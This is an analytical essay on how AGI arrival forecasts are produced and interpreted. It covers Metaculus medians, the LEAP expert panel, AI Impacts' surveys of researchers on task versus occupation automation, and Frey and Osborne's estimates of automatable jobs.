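The other problem is what the winnings will be worth. If the same trader thinks that in a quarter of the cases where general AI arrives she will be dead or money will be useless, her contract on arrival does her some good with a probability of 45% rather than 60%. The contract against arrival keeps its full 40%. Prices will therefore understate the chance of arrival, and by more if traders expect it to go badly. Interest payments don't fix this. (Metaculus points would be equally useless after a catastrophe, though forecasters haven't staked anything to get them.)

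### Why the median slips

Here are the medians for both questions from copies of the site saved at different times.

| Date of copy | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
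| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weak median moved 250 days later between the 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026 copies of Anthony's question, although only 233 days had passed. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

Suppose that general AI has the same 30% chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived yet. The median wait is then ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.7, or 1.94 years, whatever today's date is, just as ten failed rolls of a die don't bring a six any closer. The median date moves one day later each day, even though the forecaster's opinion of AI hasn't changed. In October 2025 the median on Metaculus was 717 days away, which matches a yearly chance of about 30%. In June 2026 it was 734 days away. Under this assumption, the passage of time explains 233 of the 250 days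 by which the median date slipped, leaving 17 unexplained.

The forecasters as a group didn't believe in a constant 30% chance per year, though. In June 2026, that would have put the quartiles at about April 2027 and May 2030, but they were actually November 2026 and March 2032. The wider spread suggests a mixture of people who expected the system very soon and people who expected a long wait. With a mixture, the median date can move back by more than a year for each year that passes without AI. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two views, one on which AI has a 50% chance of arriving each year and one on which it has a 10% chance. Her median is 2.25 years away. If a year passes without AI, she should lower her probability for the faster view to 36%, which puts her median almost 3.2 years away. The date has then moved back by nearly two years.

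A forecaster who extends a steady trend and finds that it reaches the required level in late 2027 has no reason to move the date later just because it's now 2026. For her, a slip of 250 days would mean that the trend had slowed.

The rest of the table shows swings large enough that this one slip of 250 days in eight months isn't much of a signal. The weak median moved four days earlier over the 250 days between Metaculus' figures for February and October 2025. A constant yearly chance would have moved it 250 days later, so forecasters must have become more optimistic over those months, or different people were forecasting. Then nearly the whole shift back came at once, when the median jumped 181 days in the 60 days between the copy that Metaculus showed on 31 August 2025 and the one from 30 October. On the strong question, copies saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, show the median moving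 seven months earlier in 17 days in early 2026.

The strong median moved about four months earlier between October 2025 and June 2026, while the weak one moved later. General pessimism about AI progress should have delayed both. Forecasters may instead have come to doubt that anyone would soon run the weak question's unusual tests, such as the Atari game. Forecasters joining or withdrawing could also have shifted either median. By October 2026 both medians had moved earlier, the weak one by about nine months and the strong one by more than two years. Assuming a constant yearly chance cannot produce such shifts.

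The movements are easier to interpret over longer periods. The strong median was 2040 in October 2022 and has been in the early 2030s in every copy since February 2025. The weak median was 18 October 2025 when a trader on Manifold opened a market about it, and that date has passed.

### Asking what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to try to avoid the long wait for answers. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

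Some LEAP questions use intersubjective resolution, where the later judgment of LEAP's own panelists decides the answer. One describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The question, as quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), asks "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

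The post pointed out the mismatch, and a second blogger worked through the consequences. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 25% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%, nearly double her own probability. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP's rule penalizes squared errors, so she should answer 38%. If the penalty were the size of the error, she should answer 25%, the share she thinks most likely. Few people filling in a long survey will do this arithmetic, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread the question. The published 23% may therefore combine answers to different questions.

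The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom experts expect to choose "rapid". It maintained that the mistake had no large effect on its findings, and the mistake did concern only one of 18 questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes another of the institute's summaries, a blog post on a later LEAP survey, for leaving out nuance that was in the full report.

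The institute's researchers defended the method by arguing that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about whether progress was rapid could not be scored. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Under this method, even a panelist who would call anything "rapid" has to predict what his more reasonable colleagues will say.

The critics replied that one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. A forecaster who thinks the panel answers at random could give the same figure as one who trusts it completely, for different reasons. The critics' remedy, which seems right, is to ask for a prediction about the panel that can be scored, and to ask separately for the plain probability, which nobody can score.

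The institute's researchers have also worked on a related method called reciprocal scoring. It scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's current forecasts, so the result is available within days, even for a question about 2100. This risks encouraging conformity, because a forecaster who notices something the other group has missed will score better if she leaves it out of her forecast. A panel that votes in 2030 reduces this risk because it will have seen by then whether she was right, but neither method helps if everyone shares the same mistake.

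### What the panel's 2050 means

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article instead describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require it in every occupation, so anyone quoting the result should say which definition they mean.

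Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does. This question is better than the one about scenarios because a majority either agrees or doesn't, so the answers are probabilities. They still include some doubt about the panel, because the institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028 and nobody knows who would be on a panel in 2050.

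The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be natural to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the condition removes the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees in this century. To put them back, one multiplies by 0.8:

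| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is around 2057. If the experts had given less than a 50% chance before 2100, there would be no unconditional median this century, even though the conditional median could still be as early as 2050.

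Metaculus medians already include the chance that the system never arrives, so the LEAP date to compare with them is 2057 rather than 2050. The median for Metaculus's strong question was February 2033 at about the same time. Different definitions may explain much of this 24-year gap, since LEAP's system has to outperform very good professionals in every office job.

Even the 40% is an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one need not be in the middle on the other. Take three invented experts:

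| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| Second | 80% | 2060 | 35% | 28% |
| Third | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

As in LEAP, the median probability is 80% and the median year is 2050, and multiplying gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the median of the three experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 28%. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply for each expert first and then take the median.

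## Surveys of AI researchers, and why jobs get later dates than tasks

AI Impacts asks for dates more directly than LEAP does. It surveys thousands of AI researchers about when machines will be able to do the work that people do. It ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, and has repeatedly found that researchers asked about tasks give much earlier dates than those asked about occupations. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks.

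The task question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

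### Who gets which question

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited every author from the previous year's papers whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. It paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. The 58% of them who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so inviting more researchers probably didn't change the forecast dates much.

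AI Impacts assigns most questions to random subsets of respondents, so nobody gets the whole questionnaire. In 2023 it had 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the answers must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents. The drawback is that respondents don't have to reconcile the two dates.

AI Impacts also randomizes the form of the answer. Half the respondents say how many years it will take until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give a probability for each of three fixed years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), these are 10, 20 and 40 years from the date of the survey for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. Each person keeps the same form throughout. Both forms produce three pairs of a year and a probability.

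### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two forms, AI Impacts has to estimate what each person would have said about all the other years. It does this by fitting a gamma distribution, whose density at t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or compresses it in time. AI Impacts chooses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's.

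In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years away high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve fits these medians very well. With a shape parameter of k = 1.5 and the 50% point set at 20 years, the curve reaches 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53 years.

Other respondents' answers are harder to fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of them. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the remaining chance from one in ten to one in 5,000. Fitting by squared error allows this because a ten-point miss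 near 0% or 100% counts no more than one near 50%.

Adamczewski tried a logarithmic penalty, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily, and then flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The use of the gamma distribution is therefore not a good reason to distrust the survey's dates.

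### Averaging people who disagree

AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year, so the joint probability for 2050 is the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for 2050. Suppose there are only two respondents, and both have exponential curves (a gamma with k = 1), which means AI has the same chance of reaching the milestone each year if it hasn't already. The optimist's median is 10 years and the pessimist's is 100.

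| Years from now | Optimist | Pessimist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

Averaging the optimist's curve (median 10 years) and the pessimist's (median 100 years) gives a joint probability of 1 − ½ × (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100)) after t years. This reaches 50% after about 26 years, so a joint 50% date can lie much closer to the optimist's than to the pessimist's. By 55 years, the mean of the two medians, the joint probability is already 65%. Later dates depend mostly on the pessimist. Even with the optimist at almost 100%, the joint probability only reaches 90% when the pessimist reaches 80%, after 232 years.

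Averaging years instead of probabilities wouldn't work with the real answers, because some people gave enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for the 50% date was 1,310 years away for HLMI and 784,000 years away for FAOL.

Adamczewski prefers the median curve, which uses the middle respondent's probability in each year. To see the difference, add a third person to the example, with a median of 30 years. The mean curve now reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 3, 28 and 181 years, and the median curve after 5, 30 and 100 years. They nearly agree on the 50% date, but the mean curve starts earlier and finishes much later. The survey data show the same pattern. Here are Adamczewski's dates for the 2023 survey:

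| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma fits, mean curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma fits, mean curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, flexible fits, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues have 2116 where this run of their method gives 2110.)

The median curve narrows the range considerably, but Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. It can also make a divided group look more certain than it is. He considered a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines 0.1% and 10% into 1%, while the ordinary mean gives 5%. But it doesn't work here, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined result 0%, and many respondents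 answered 0%.

The date of 2073 comes mostly from pooling the two questions with equal weight, since his methods hardly change the 50% date for either question. He pooled them because writers tend to quote only the earlier date. He checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date from either question. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had also led with the HLMI date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, conceding in the same sentence that it was "biasedly" leaving out FAOL. Pooling prevents this selection, but if one group misunderstood its question, half of the pooled answers are about something else.

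None of these single dates shows how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. The researchers may not realize this, since only 10% said "a lot" when AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. The narrow confidence band in AI Impacts' charts measures how precisely the survey estimates the average, not how much respondents disagree, so it gets thinner as more people reply, even if they agree no more than before.

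### Four surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is AI Impacts' report on its latest survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the survey's main figures. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even the newest results come from people who had not seen any of the AI systems released since 2024.

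| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these dates vary slightly between publications. The first report of the 2016 survey put FAOL at about 2138. AI Impacts originally gave an HLMI date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the date by a year.

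The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. ChatGPT was released in that period, which may well be why. AI Impacts also asks about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

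The FAOL date varies more, partly because of the shape of its curve. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 733 years to reach 80%. On a curve that flat, a change of a few points in the average answer can move the date by a decade or more. The 48-year drop between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, but opinion probably changed less than the size of the drop would imply.

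### Why jobs come later

Automating every task (HLMI) is as demanding a condition as automating every job (FAOL). The last few jobs could take decades to automate, but each would include something that machines can't yet do better and more cheaply than people, so HLMI wouldn't have arrived either. On a literal reading, FAOL should even come slightly first, because it only requires that someone *could* build the machines.

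Curve fitting doesn't create the gap either, since it is already present in the raw answers from 2023 that Adamczewski reports:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance (median answer) | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years (median answer) | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 10 years (mean answer) | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Chance within 20 years (median answer) | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 20 years (mean answer) | 34.7% | 12.3% |

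In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest four possible explanations. The journal version drops two of them, that respondents took the question about occupations to include adoption and that they considered physical work only when answering that question. The other two are that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that only the FAOL question follows questions about particular occupations. The survey's results allow a rough test of each.

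**Disruption.** The HLMI question asks people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such clause, so its respondents may have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. The mean answers for the next ten years are 18.3% with the clause and 6.0% without it. If both groups expect the same technical progress and the clause explains the whole gap, the FAOL group must see a 67% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation within ten years. The same calculation gives 65% for 20 years, although the risk should be higher over a longer period. Few people think such a disruption is that likely, so the clause can explain only a small part of the gap.

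After testing the questions on people who thought aloud, Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have taken FAOL to require that employers use the machines, despite being instructed otherwise. Adoption can take decades, so this misreading could add many years to the forecasts. But it should also delay the dates for individual occupations, and it doesn't seem to. Among respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median chance that retail salespeople would be fully automatable by 2073 was 90%, compared with 10% for all occupations. Respondents apparently have no general difficulty imagining an automated occupation. They could still be counting adoption for a few jobs, such as surgeon or judge, where they expect the public to insist on a human, and those few would be enough to delay FAOL.

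The respondents didn't expect robotics to take long enough to explain the gap between tasks and occupations, even if "task" made them think of computer work and "occupation" made them think of plumbers and nurses. They put the 50% date for installing the electrical wiring in a new home at 2040, 17 years after the survey. They gave later dates to some purely intellectual tasks, with 22 years for proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish and 27 years for solving famous open problems in mathematics.

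The FAOL group also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers by O\*NET job family. Computer and mathematical work had the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management, and the arts. Construction and repair weren't in the top five. AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own profession is to automate, but what matters here is which jobs they had in mind when they gave their dates. Healthcare and laboratory science do involve skilled manual work, so physical work may partly explain the late dates, though it evidently isn't the main reason.

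Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name the occupation they expect to be automated last and estimate a date for it. FAOL can't come before the last occupation, so anyone who has just written "80 years" for that occupation is unlikely to write 20 for FAOL. The HLMI group isn't asked to think of the hardest task, so its members can easily picture typical tasks and answer for those. This explanation fits the results best, since it predicts early dates for retail salespeople and late ones for FAOL. AI Impacts could test it by having half of the HLMI group first name the task they think will be hardest to automate and estimate a date for it.

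Researchers who are asked when machines will do "every task" may answer as if the question meant "nearly all", and a 2019 survey offers some indirect support for this. Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The survey asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. HLMI is a much harder condition, because it covers every task and requires the machines to be cheaper as well. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the 90% threshold by 2060, almost the same date as AI Impacts got for HLMI in 2016 and 2022. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the same people date both 90% and 99% of tasks, the date for 99% was 25 years later, so researchers seem to think that the last tasks will be slow when they have to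 consider them separately.

If that is right, the HLMI dates are too early for what the definition literally requires. But the FAOL dates could still be too late, since asking people to think of an occupation that is hard to automate could just as easily make them exaggerate how long automating it will take. Another answer in the survey gives a reason to doubt a gap of half a century. AI Impacts asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. Machines that can do almost every task can presumably do almost all research, and at ten times the present speed, the 50 years of progress between the two median answers would take five years.

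The 50% date for FAOL isn't a typical researcher's opinion. Adamczewski found that answers about FAOL for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with relatively few people in between. HLMI answers show no such split. The 50% date for FAOL is roughly where the two clusters balance, and few respondents hold the view it appears to express. The split could come from people interpreting the question differently, perhaps with one cluster reading FAOL much as the respondents asked about HLMI read HLMI.

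AI Impacts has a third estimate that uses neither definition. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covered a single area, and AI won't reach human level in every area until the slowest one does.

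### Fixing the years or the probabilities

The dates also depend heavily on whether a survey gives people fixed probabilities and asks for years, or gives them fixed years and asks for probabilities. In 2023, the combined 50% date for HLMI was 2040 with fixed probabilities and 2057 with fixed years. The date that AI Impacts publishes, 2047, gives the two forms equal weight. Fixed years have produced later dates for both HLMI and individual occupations in every survey for which Grace and colleagues report the comparison.

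Nobody has established why the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions get different answers. One possibility is that the fixed-years form makes doubt easier to express. A skeptic can answer 0% for all three years. With fixed probabilities, she has to name a year by which she would be 90% sure, so she can only show her doubt by giving a very distant date. More than 15% of the FAOL respondents who were given fixed years did answer 0% for 50 years ahead. But the difference also appears for retail salespeople, whose automation few respondents seem to doubt, so this can't be the whole explanation.

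Grace and colleagues don't know whether fixing the probabilities or fixing the years gives more accurate forecasts. This matters when comparing surveys, because many researchers have used only one form. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities, as did Gruetzemacher and colleagues, so both probably got earlier dates than they would have with fixed years. The form of the question doesn't explain the drop between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, because the combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, longer than either form gave in 2023.

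The effects of the two wordings add up. In 2023, AI Impacts put different versions of the question to researchers drawn from the same population in the same month. A researcher asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to automate all tasks would typically have said 2043. One asked for the chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2073 would typically have said 10%.

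### Who doesn't answer

The response rate among invited researchers fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

These rates are ordinary for such a large survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's leader Katja Grace answers its critics, cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%, and gives an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. It also mentions a more recent survey of AI researchers with a 4% response rate. These comparisons are a fair reply to the criticism that the survey is unusually weak, but a low response rate can bias any survey if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

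Most of Grace's other replies concern the survey's questions about human extinction, but several also apply to the dates. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people can't easily opt in because they have strong opinions on a particular issue. Enthusiasts also don't seem to dominate the sample, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Few people leave after seeing the questions, as 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

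AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did (11 years sooner in the preprint's figures). Grace therefore argues that an unbiased survey would give earlier dates. But correcting for the lower response rate would move the average by less than a year, even if half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia.

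Checks like this only catch differences that correlate with something AI Impacts can look up, such as gender or place of study. AI Impacts can't look up why a researcher ignored the email, which could be because they dismiss the idea of AGI or because they are too busy working on it. In 2024 it gave people a link where they could explain why they were declining. Only 12 of the thousands who didn't take part used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

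AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers published at the six venues, where the companies that build the most advanced models publish less and less. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented for this reason.

Surveys that include many academics probably give later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample is small, and doubting explosive growth is different from expecting HLMI later, but the two opinions tend to go together.

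Adding more company researchers wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate, because they presumably share the bias towards early dates that AI Impacts suspects in people who work on AGI. But company researchers also see new systems months before anyone else. Of the 25 researchers in the interviews, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If that happens, the authors whom AI Impacts can reach will more often judge progress by systems that the companies have already surpassed.

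## Expert labels of which jobs can be automated

Surveys can ask experts which occupations on a list machines could take over. This gives a share of jobs, which a forecaster then has to turn into a date. AI Impacts instead asks researchers to estimate when all occupations will be automated.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives the best-known estimate, that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation". Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and Michael Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. People often cite their figure as a forecast that machines will take half of all jobs within 20 years, which is much more than they claimed.

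### Seventy labels and 702 scores

Frey and Osborne matched the 2010 version of O\*NET to employment statistics, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million workers. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 of these occupations and labelled each by whether state-of-the-art equipment could do its tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all its tasks, if necessary after someone had simplified them (as when builders assemble parts of a house in a factory instead of on site), and a 0 otherwise. They gave 37 occupations a 1 and 33 a 0.

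To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET variables that measure what they thought machines would find hard:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces)
- creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others)

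They then trained a classifier on the 70 examples to predict the label from the nine variables. It gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations scoring above 0.7 counted as high risk and accounted for 47% of employment. Those below 0.3 accounted for 33%, and the rest 19%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given a random occupation labelled 1 and a random occupation labelled 0, the classifier scores the first higher about 89% of the time. So the labels follow a pattern in the nine variables. But a classifier trained on consistent mistakes would reproduce them just as well, so this test can't show that the labels were right.

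Some of the labels look doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, note that the group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O\*NET tasks include giving advice and interviewing staff. They also object to the assumption that data would be available. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional jobs labelled automatable, 12 score average or above on "getting information", so collecting the data is part of the work machines would have to do.

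The classifier's estimates didn't always match the labels either. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that the group labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% chance of being automatable. Frey and Osborne had intended the classifier to correct the occasional wrong label. But they chose these 70 occupations because they felt surest about them, so a disagreement this large is a reason for concern about the estimates for the other 632.

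The scores also contradict part of the theory behind them, which held that jobs requiring manual dexterity are harder to automate. High-risk occupations require more dexterity on average than low-risk ones (36 against 22 on O\*NET's scale). Coelli and Borland suspect the labelling is at fault, because they found no relation between dexterity and the original labels, and using simpler classifiers didn't remove the problem.

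### What "a decade or two" rested on

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But the question they used to label jobs had no date and, taken literally, was about what the equipment of 2013 could do.

The same phrase appears earlier in Frey and Osborne's paper, in the discussion of obstacles to automation. They cite a robotics roadmap for the view that robots are unlikely to match human perception and manipulation fully within a decade or two, and a study that reached a similar conclusion about whole-brain emulation (a digital copy of a human brain). Both are estimates of how long the hard problems will last. They are a reason to expect surgeons and negotiators to keep their jobs until the 2030s, but not to expect telemarketers to lose theirs by then. For jobs without those obstacles, Frey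 and Osborne thought automation was largely possible already, given enough data, and they declined to predict how fast employers would adopt it.

The probabilities measure how likely an occupation is to be automatable, not how soon it will be automated, although Frey and Osborne did suggest reading them as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations going first. A score of 0.9 means that an occupation with these nine characteristics very likely belongs with the automatable ones. Frey and Osborne say that we can only judge whether this is true once someone automates the occupation, "at some indeterminate point in the future". A job that machines will certainly take over in 2060 should score close to 1, and so should one that they took over last year.

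Probabilities near the middle of the scale are even worse guides to when a job will be automated. The classifier starts from even odds for every occupation and moves away from them only as far as similar labelled occupations allow. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 labelled ones therefore stays near 0.5 for lack of information. Reading the probabilities as a timeline turns that lack of information into a prediction that the occupation will be automated after telemarketers and before surgeons.

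Few workers were in occupations with middling scores, and Frey and Osborne also took this to mean that automation would come in two waves, separated by a "technological plateau". Coelli and Borland think the gap much more likely comes from how the scores were calculated. A classifier of this type pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and the group had labelled almost as many occupations automatable as not automatable.

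Even as a measure of feasibility, the 47% depends on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for employees only, which gives 48% at a cut-off of 0.7:

| Minimum score for "high risk" | Share of US employees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

### Counting occupations, workers or tasks

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) estimated that a far lower share of jobs were automatable, averaging 9% across 21 mostly rich countries and ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Their later estimate for the United States was also 9%. They argued that counting whole occupations exaggerates the risk, because occupations labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate.

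They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores vary with the tasks that workers in an international survey report doing in their jobs, rather than collecting new opinions about machines. They then used the resulting formula to give each worker a separate score.

Imagine an occupation, claims clerk, with 1,000 workers and ten tasks. Machines can do the seven tasks that consist of checking and filing forms, but not the three that involve interviewing claimants, calming them down and settling disputes. Of the clerks, 260 do only the seven form tasks, and 740 do all ten. Suppose Frey and Osborne's classifier gives the occupation 0.75, while the formula gives 0.95 to each of the 260 and 0.68 to each of the 740, which still averages about 0.75.

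| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs in occupations scoring above 0.7 | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Workers who individually score above 0.7 | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Tasks machines can do, added up over all workers | 7,000 of 9,220 (76%) |

All three rows describe the same clerks and the same machines. The first two rows also have the same average risk, and differ only because most of the clerks fall just below the cut-off when each is scored individually.

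Coelli and Borland dispute this usual explanation of why 47% became 9%. They think the survey of workers mostly blurs the differences *between* occupations, because it sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and asks about a limited set of tasks. Suppose one occupation scores 0.95 and another of the same size scores 0.35, and the survey data don't distinguish them. The formula then gives every worker 0.65, and the share at high risk drops from half to zero, even if all the workers within each occupation do the same tasks.

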